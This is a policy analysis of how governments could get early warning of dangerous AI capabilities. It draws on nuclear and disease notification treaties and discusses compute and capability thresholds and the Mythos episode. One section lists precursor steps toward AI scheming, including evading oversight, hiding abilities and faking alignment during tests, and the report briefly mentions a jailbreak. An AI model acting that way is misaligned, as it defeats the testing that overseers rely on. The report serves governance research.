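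A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish officials pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency released a statement of a few sentences. The Soviet Union did not give a full account until late August, at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

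After the Chernobyl explosion, governments agreed on a treaty unusually quickly. A special session adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Fallout across Europe had given many governments a reason to act, and the IAEA gave them a place to negotiate. The Soviet Union and its rivals were already members, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had frightened people around the world, but it did no harm outside the United States and produced no treaty.

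The terms are in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The duty to notify applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel.
2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

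A government must report accidents at company-run facilities as well as its own, because the Convention covers "persons or legal entities" under the government's jurisdiction. The Cold War agreements had no such link to private companies. Each government must make sure its operators tell it in time, and the Convention leaves the method to national law.

The government must report the accident in two stages. First, it must "forthwith" report the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly add what it knows about the cause, the likely course of the accident, the composition and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures outside the site. It only has to share the information it has at the time and update it as the emergency develops, so it can't justify waiting for a complete picture. Neighbouring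 countries can use the wind forecast and an estimate of the release to start protecting people long before the cause is known.

Both the first notice and the later details go to the IAEA and to the states that the release may affect. The IAEA passes the first notice to its other members and to relevant international organisations, and gives them the details on request. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all times. The deadline of "forthwith" is not defined in hours, which makes it harder to prove that a report was late.

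The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not include nuclear weapons in its list of facilities. The list covers reactors "wherever located", which would include one on a submarine, but not a warhead that burns in a crashed aircraft. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but they are not required to. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty have all declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. An AI convention would probably have to accept a similar gap for military systems, at least at first.

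The Convention also gives nobody, including the IAEA, the right to enter a site to check whether an accident has happened. A state "providing information" must answer requests for more, as far as is reasonably practicable, but a government that reports nothing can avoid this duty. If a year of talks fails to settle a dispute, an injured state can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other party opted out of those procedures when it joined.

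### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. News of the accident spread worldwide within hours, so the warning mattered less than the information that followed. Japan sent the IAEA regular updates, but they contained so little information that the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for better communication and flew to Tokyo within a week. Japan first rated the accident at 4 on the seven-point international scale. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the level of Chernobyl, on 12 April. Much of this delay occurred because officials did not know the condition of the reactors, as instruments had failed and workers could not get near them.

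In early April the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, began releasing about 11,500 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for water that was more dangerous. South Korea complained that nobody had consulted it. Its case under the Convention was weak, because the Convention requires notice only if a release could matter for safety in another country, and the government responsible for the release is the first to judge whether it could.

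In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from used nuclear fuel. No government reported an accident, and when the IAEA asked its members whether they knew of a source, none said that it did. *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) compares the European measurements and traces the release to the southern Urals in Russia. It infers from the chemistry that the release happened at a late stage in reprocessing nuclear fuel. The Mayak complex, which reprocesses fuel, is in that region, but Russia denied that an accident had taken place there.

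Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Convention. The levels that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, as Masson and colleagues point out, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance for other countries. France's radiation safety institute estimated that people within a few kilometres of the source would have needed protection, but they lived in the country of origin. Scientists found the source region within weeks because ruthenium drifts across borders and detectors can identify it. Most AI incidents leave no such evidence abroad, so a government that hid one could rely on that as well as on a narrowly defined duty to report.

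### How the health regulations work

By the end of the twentieth century, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002, the Regulations therefore did not require China to report it, and the World Health Organization received no official report until February 2003. SARS killed almost 800 people. In 2005 governments rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that might become an international emergency, including one with an unknown cause, and the new version took effect in 2007.

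The decision tool is a one-page flow chart in Annex 2 with four questions. Governments must report even one case of four diseases to WHO without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Gomez and colleagues modelled their list of AI events for immediate escalation on this list. Governments must always apply the questions to other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and to anything else that looks dangerous. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO.

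The cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan shows how the questions work. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission knew of 27 patients, and its information supports these answers:

1. Is the public health impact serious? Yes. Seven of the patients were severely ill.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? Yes. Doctors had not identified the cause.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? Possibly. The commission said it had found no clear sign that the disease passed between people, but Wuhan has about 11 million residents and an international airport.
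4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? Probably. Annex 2 asks whether similar events have led to restrictions before, and SARS had.

The first two answers were enough, so officials did not need to know whether the disease was contagious. Contagion was the hardest thing to establish and the most embarrassing to admit. Under the rule, officials can be uncertain about any two of the four questions as long as the other two are clear.

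National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. Each country sends the notice through its national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. A government can therefore follow the rules and still take three days to notify WHO after its national officials hear of an outbreak. The time limits do not cover earlier delays in a hospital or a city office. A similar rule for AI would need to specify whether the time limit starts when an engineer notices a problem, when the company confirms it or when a ministry hears of it.

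Under Article 9, WHO can use reports from other sources, such as doctors, news sites and other countries, without waiting for the government concerned to report. It then asks that government to verify them, and the government must first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share its information with other states. A government therefore gains less by staying silent. The IAEA had no equivalent procedure in 2017 and could only ask its members and publish their answers. Like the IAEA, though, WHO has no right to enter a country without permission.

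### How consistently officials report

In *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein and colleagues (2011) tested whether officials agree on which outbreaks Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations requires them to notify. They sent descriptions of ten invented outbreaks to the focal points of 193 countries, about three quarters of which replied, and an expert panel judged the same cases separately. Median agreement with the panel was 82% on the events it considered notifiable, but only 51% on the events it did not.

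The officials also disagreed with one another on the harder cases. On four of the ten events the median majority was 55%, so two officials picked at random would give the same answer only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51), which is about what chance would produce. Officials mostly erred on the side of caution, and were more likely to report something unnecessary than to miss something important. That bias suits a warning system if WHO can handle the extra reports. But these were written exercises, so the officials did not have to justify their decisions to a minister worried about tourism.

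Evidence on reporting speed is mixed. Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection*, studied outbreaks that WHO had confirmed between 1996 and 2009. The typical time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the time until the public heard about it fell from 40 days to 19. The new Regulations cannot explain much of this improvement, because they applied for only the last two and a half years of the period, whereas electronic reporting and the internet spread throughout it.

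A later study, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma et al., 2020), examined 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. Countries got faster at detecting and ending outbreaks, but slower at notifying WHO. With better laboratories and surveillance, a government can learn of an outbreak sooner without being any quicker to tell others. If the same holds for AI, better tests and monitoring inside companies would not by themselves bring earlier warnings to other countries.

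### COVID-19

The earliest known patients in Wuhan fell ill in early December 2019. On 27 December a hospital doctor, Zhang Jixian, reported a group of unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials. Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December, and they leaked online within hours. The next day the commission published a short statement. WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website, while WHO staff elsewhere saw a post about the outbreak on ProMED, a disease-alert service run by scientists. WHO learned of the outbreak through sources that Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets it use, before China reported it to WHO.

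WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, after the Regulations' 24-hour deadline, and by then it had counted 44 patients. WHO told all its members on 5 January. Several Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus's genome, but the sequence, which other countries needed to build tests, did not become public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. On 20 January, Chinese officials confirmed that the virus passed between people.

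WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", then the highest level of alert under the Regulations, after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided over whether to advise declaring one. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that day. Outside China, there were still fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths.

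WHO raised its formal alarm over COVID-19 about a month after it first heard of the outbreak. That was early enough for most countries to prepare, but few did. WHO advised them to look for cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts. *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had asked for, called February 2020 a lost month. Most governments had waited to see how the disease would develop. Many took the situation seriously only after 11 March, when WHO's Director-General described it as a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the International Health Regulations. By then WHO had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

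The panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, eight days earlier, and that the Regulations did more to hold WHO back than to help it act fast. An earlier declaration probably would not have changed much, since governments did little in the forty days that followed the actual one. The delay in confirming that the virus was contagious probably did more damage, because other countries needed that information to choose the right precautions. China had an obvious motive for its reluctance, since countries that report outbreaks often face travel bans.

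### The amended regulations

In June 2024, WHO's members agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The main change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one when an infectious disease is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. Because "pandemic" now has a definition and a procedure, governments can no longer treat the older declaration, a "public health emergency of international concern", as a mild first step and wait for someone to use the word. No outbreak had tested the new level when the amendments took effect, so it is unknown whether governments will respond sooner.

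The amendments also require each country to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and set up a committee of member states to help with compliance. A new financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries pay for the surveillance and laboratories they need before they can report anything. The amendments keep the two-out-of-four rule and the 24-hour deadline. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, so it is not bound by them. Even in countries that accepted them, WHO's advice during an emergency is still not binding, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

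## Which AI capabilities could trigger a warning?

The International Health Regulations can list smallpox by name because doctors agree on what it is, but developers and governments do not agree on what makes an AI model dangerous. A capability trigger therefore has to rely on something people can measure or judge. Proposed triggers use the amount of computation spent on training a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, its progress through the simpler skills that lead to those abilities, or the opinion of outside experts.

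### Compute thresholds

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before the run starts. For large language models, the standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers in the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model's own calculation takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

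Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens of data (1.5 × 10¹³) takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, is roughly this size.

This model is well above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Pistillo and Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it is responsible for showing this.

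The American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could have trained the same model without reporting it. With the same training data, a model would have needed about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that threshold. Developers of models above it had to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The Commerce Department had proposed that they report every quarter. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill of June 2026 also use a reference point of about 10²⁶ FLOP, according to GCSP.

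Compute thresholds are easy to apply. Developers need only arithmetic to tell whether a model crosses one, and outsiders can partly check the result because large training runs need thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers. But computation is steadily becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. Scholefield and colleagues report one suggestion to revise thresholds every couple of months, and another for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them. Fixed thresholds can also become too strict. One draft treaty they describe would ban all training above 2.5 ×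 10²⁵ FLOP, which would rule out the model in the example at its 2024 size of 5 × 10²⁵.

The other reason is that developers now use a lot of computation after the main training run. They train the model further on reasoning problems or let it work longer on each question, and researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation, so it might never come near a compute threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*.

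Specialists disagree about using training compute to set thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that some thresholds should use training compute divided them more than any other. Respondents outside the private sector tended to favour using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (an average of 0.79), while those in the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17). In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 said that compute thresholds should not be used alone. Compute thresholds seem best used as an easy first filter to help officials choose which models to ask about.

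### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger, but someone has to run the tests and interpret the results, and the tests produce both false positives and false negatives.

Most of the published thresholds followed the Seoul summit of May 2024. There, 16 developers promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for severe risk and explain what they would do when a model reached one. They also promised to give "trusted actors", including their "respective home governments", details too sensitive to publish, but only "as appropriate". *AI risk thresholds*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, urged governments to agree interim thresholds of their own at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but they did not.

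The companies did more. By late 2025 twelve developers had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR. Ten of the twelve had signed at Seoul. None of the twelve was from mainland China, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had also signed at Seoul. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits the company policies with providing a foundation for later laws in California and New York.

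OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set a separate list of thresholds for each kind of danger.

**Biology.** The companies' definitions are most alike here. OpenAI's High level and the first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both cover models that would give people with basic technical training enough help to produce known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's second threshold applies when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its definition. Google DeepMind's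 September 2025 definition was looser and covered models that gave people with low or medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber operations if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, but Anthropic does not.

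**Automated AI research.** A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's much higher threshold applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. The company rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In February, it had conceded on its policy page that ruling out that a model had reached its previous research threshold was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like".

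Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It merged automated research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and added a category of "tracked capability levels". In an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomed the new levels but found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

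In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy. The framework covers all three fields and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which development or release should stop. Chinese companies have been less specific. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

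### What companies promise to tell governments

The promises to governments are weaker than the thresholds. Anthropic went furthest in 2024, when it promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its basic protections. Under the policy in force since July 2026, it no longer promises this and commits only to drawing up recommendations on detecting and responding to advanced biological and chemical threats, and sharing them "with policymakers". It does promise to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. That deadline is useful, but it does not cover weapons or cyber attacks.

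Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, still listed the promise in July 2026. The word "unmitigated" leaves a large gap, because a company that trusts its own safeguards can consider the risk mitigated and report nothing.

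According to Pistillo and Stix, OpenAI's original framework contained no promise to notify a government. Yet the company has given some of the clearest public warnings. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching the High level for biology, and the next month it released a model rated High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported a similar warning from OpenAI about cyber capability that December.

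The most serious warning concerned Astra, a model still in development. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which every government could read at the same time. But the announcement gave no test results, and OpenAI promised only to work with unnamed "relevant government agencies" on testing. "Cannot rule out" is a good model for a trigger because, like the two-out-of-four rule for disease outbreaks, it allows a warning while the most important fact is still uncertain.

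Crossing a threshold can delay a company's work and increase the computation it needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on the company's largest planned run, and new monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computation it covered. A separate security incident was partly responsible for these measures. Even so, disruption on this scale gives a company a strong reason to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold.

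The specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly opposed letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone do so (−0.42). Respondents outside the private sector agreed much more strongly than those within it that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.33 against 0.5). The survey may have tilted respondents towards thresholds, since it included no direct question about whether they were a good idea. It also offered no option for notifying a foreign government.

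### Precursor capabilities

Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, want developers to report the steps that come before a threshold, so that warnings arrive earlier. They define a precursory capability as a skill without which the dangerous one would be impossible. By analogy, a burglar who wants to empty a vault needs to pick locks, which requires steady hands and some knowledge of how locks work.

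They arrange these skills in zones that run towards a red line. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In shortened form, the steps are:

1. The model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it.
2. It can reason about the exact oversight it is under, and about its goals differing from those of its overseers.
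3. It can work out that discovery would make success less likely, and that it would need to evade or weaken the oversight.
4. It can pursue goals covertly, hide its abilities and pretend during tests to share its developers' aims.
5. It can do all this under strong oversight.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes an "early warning pipeline". A developer would report each step toward the red line to an AI security institute as soon as an internal test revealed it, without waiting for release. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model neared the red line, and could classify it. Institutes would also alert other institutes that could keep the information safe. None of the company policies contains anything so clearly international.

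This approach would produce many reports that mean little on their own. Most current models can already do the first step, so an institute would have to follow the trend and ignore most single reports. Developers would also reveal their progress months before release to an office that might share it with another country. The map of steps could also be wrong, since a model might reach the dangerous ability by a route that isn't on it. A model that has reached the fourth step can also hide the evidence. Pistillo and Stix offer their list as an illustration and say that a working version would need far more detail.

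For some dangers the trend is easy to see. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises, and by November a newer model scored 76%. A government that received only those two scores would have had good reason to start looking at its defences.

### Expert alerts

The first three designs all depend on the developer to report, but the European Union has added a route that does not. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts, the reasons for the alert, and the developer's point of contact. After informing a board of member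 states' representatives, the Commission may demand documents or test the model. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if the model was trained with too little computation to trigger the two-week notice.

The arrangement resembles the World Health Organization's right to act on reports from doctors and news sites. It is cheap, and the experts have no product to protect. But they will mostly know only what developers have published or what the AI Office can obtain for them, so they could go months without noticing a model that a company is using only internally. The panel also has no duty to issue an alert, and Article 90 does not provide for sending alerts to governments outside the Union.

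### The Claude Mythos models

Governments learned of a dangerous capability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos models in 2026, but not through any of these triggers. In tests, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in real open-source software. It found thousands that the software's makers did not know about, across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. It also wrote an attack that combined four browser flaws to break out of two layers of protection. Anthropic's previous model had almost never written a working attack on the same tasks. The company had not trained Mythos specially for security work, and attributed the jump to general gains in coding and reasoning.

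Outsiders learned about the model in this order:

- **Late March.** An error in Anthropic's web publishing system exposed internal documents describing the model, AI Central reports.
- **The week before launch.** Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, four other AI developers and two security companies, to discuss what to do if AI came to favour attackers.
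- **7 April.** Anthropic announced the model and withheld it from the public. It gave access to 12 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 others, so that they could fix flaws in their software first.
- **The following week.** The UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results.
- **June.** Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and released a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public.

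What other governments learned about Mythos depended on their contact with Anthropic. Britain had tested the model and, according to its AI minister, had already acted on the findings. Its institute judged Mythos a significant advance, but could not say whether the model would succeed in attacking well-defended systems. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test Mythos. The EU's AI Office was in regular contact with the company, but would not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

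The Decoder attributes Britain's advantage to its institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. That explains why Anthropic would want Britain's help, but it gives a country without such an institute no way to get a warning.

The formal triggers would not have done much better. Anthropic's own policy has no cyber threshold, so the company withheld Mythos by choice. From a European compute notice, the Commission would have learned that the model was large, but not that it could break into a browser. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. Commission guidelines count some internal use as market release, so her point is open to dispute, but officials should not have to settle that question while dealing with an urgent security problem.

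The American government had far more information than its allies, and still had no settled procedure. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that the company called narrow. The action included export restrictions that essentially barred foreign users, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the players made up the rules as they went, and proposes a permanent centre for sharing such information.

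Britain's access was also insecure, because Anthropic could choose whether to grant it. Kelly writes, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK institute test it first, although similar American organisations had received access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

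## How early and how reliable can a capability warning be?

A government that can test a model still has to decide how far below a dangerous level of capability to set its warning threshold, and how much to trust the test result. Nuclear inspectors and astronomers have faced similar decisions, and both adopted numerical criteria.

### Warnings that start at a number

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. They start from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA safeguards glossary lists this as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

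The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It assumes the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and made the rest of the weapon.

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
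| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The last column shows how soon inspections should reveal that a significant quantity has gone missing. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the goal for metal is longer than that. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. Weekly inspections would be expensive and intrusive, which probably explains the gap. An AI regime could make the same mistake if it tested every quarter for the testers' convenience.

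For most states, the agency now also maps "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps that would yield one significant quantity, and uses the maps to plan how often to inspect. They resemble the list of precursor skills that Pistillo and Stix proposed for AI.

Astronomers have an easier task, because asteroids' orbits follow known laws and nobody is trying to conceal them. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies set up on a United Nations recommendation, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. More expensive steps have stricter conditions. Space agencies start planning a mission to deflect an object if it is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Governments should start preparing on the ground if an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting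 within 20 years.

The network first used its warning threshold for 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile had found on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025 the network announced a 1.3% chance of an impact on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week. Such a rise is normal because, as observations narrow the range of possible paths, the Earth takes up a larger share of that range until further observations rule out an impact.

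The 2024 YR4 warning was correct even though the asteroid will miss. The threshold for a warning is a 1% chance of impact, so most warnings should be followed by a miss. This one included the probability and left almost eight years to act. No AI developer can calculate the chance of a disaster so precisely, and more testing does not reliably settle the question. But an AI regime could likewise give notice at a low threshold and reserve expensive action for a higher one.

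### The lead-time rule

For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is how long a model's successors will take to grow from the trigger level to the dangerous level. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

Lead time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ trigger level)

Usable warning = lead time − gap between tests − time for analysis and decisions

The usable warning must be longer than the time needed to respond.

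Suppose capability doubles every four months and the trigger is set at a quarter of the dangerous level. The lead time is then two doublings, or eight months. If the developer tests every three months, a model can cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Analysing the results takes another month, which leaves as little as four months to respond. A government that needs six months to secure its hospitals' computers would have to set the trigger lower or require more frequent tests.

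A doubling time of four months was close to the pace measured in 2025. One common measure of capability is the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a person would need. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this length grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. It tripled in seven months, which is a doubling every 4.4 months.

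Progress has since sped up, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation inside the company. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the doubling time for task length shrank in proportion, it would now be about 2.3 months. That conversion is rough, because the two measures differ and METR studied only one company.

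| Pace of progress | Doubling time (months) | Lead time from a quarter of the dangerous level (months) | Left after four months of testing and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 times faster | 2.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 times faster | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.8 times faster | 1.6 | 3.1 | −0.9 |

On METR's central estimate, the warning would come less than three weeks before the dangerous model. At the upper end of the interval, it would come nearly a month after. For comparison, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had about two months to fix flaws, and many systems take longer to repair.

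Testing every two weeks would recover much of the lost time, leaving about three months of usable warning at the faster pace. To get four months with quarterly tests, the trigger would have to be lowered to about an eleventh of the dangerous level, where it would flag many models of no special concern.

One month for analysis may also be too short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At the current pace, warnings delayed that long for outside review would arrive about two months after the danger. Officials would therefore have to act on provisional results and correct them later.

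The formula also assumes steady growth. Hacking ability jumped so sharply with Mythos Preview that a trigger based on the previous model's success rate would have given almost no notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow. A wide buffer helps with such jumps, but no fixed buffer is guaranteed to be wide enough.

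### False alarms and missed models

A warning can arrive in time and still be wrong. Suppose developers produce 20 frontier models in a year, and two of them cross a dangerous capability threshold. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would give, on average, 1.6 true alarms (2 × 0.8) and 1.8 false ones (18 × 0.1). More than half of the alarms would be false, even though the test looks fairly accurate, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

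A regime could run a second, equally accurate test and require both to come out positive. It could also raise the alarm if either did. If the tests made their errors independently, the results would be:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Two tests, both positive | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Two tests, at least one positive | 1.92 | 3.42 | 0.08 |

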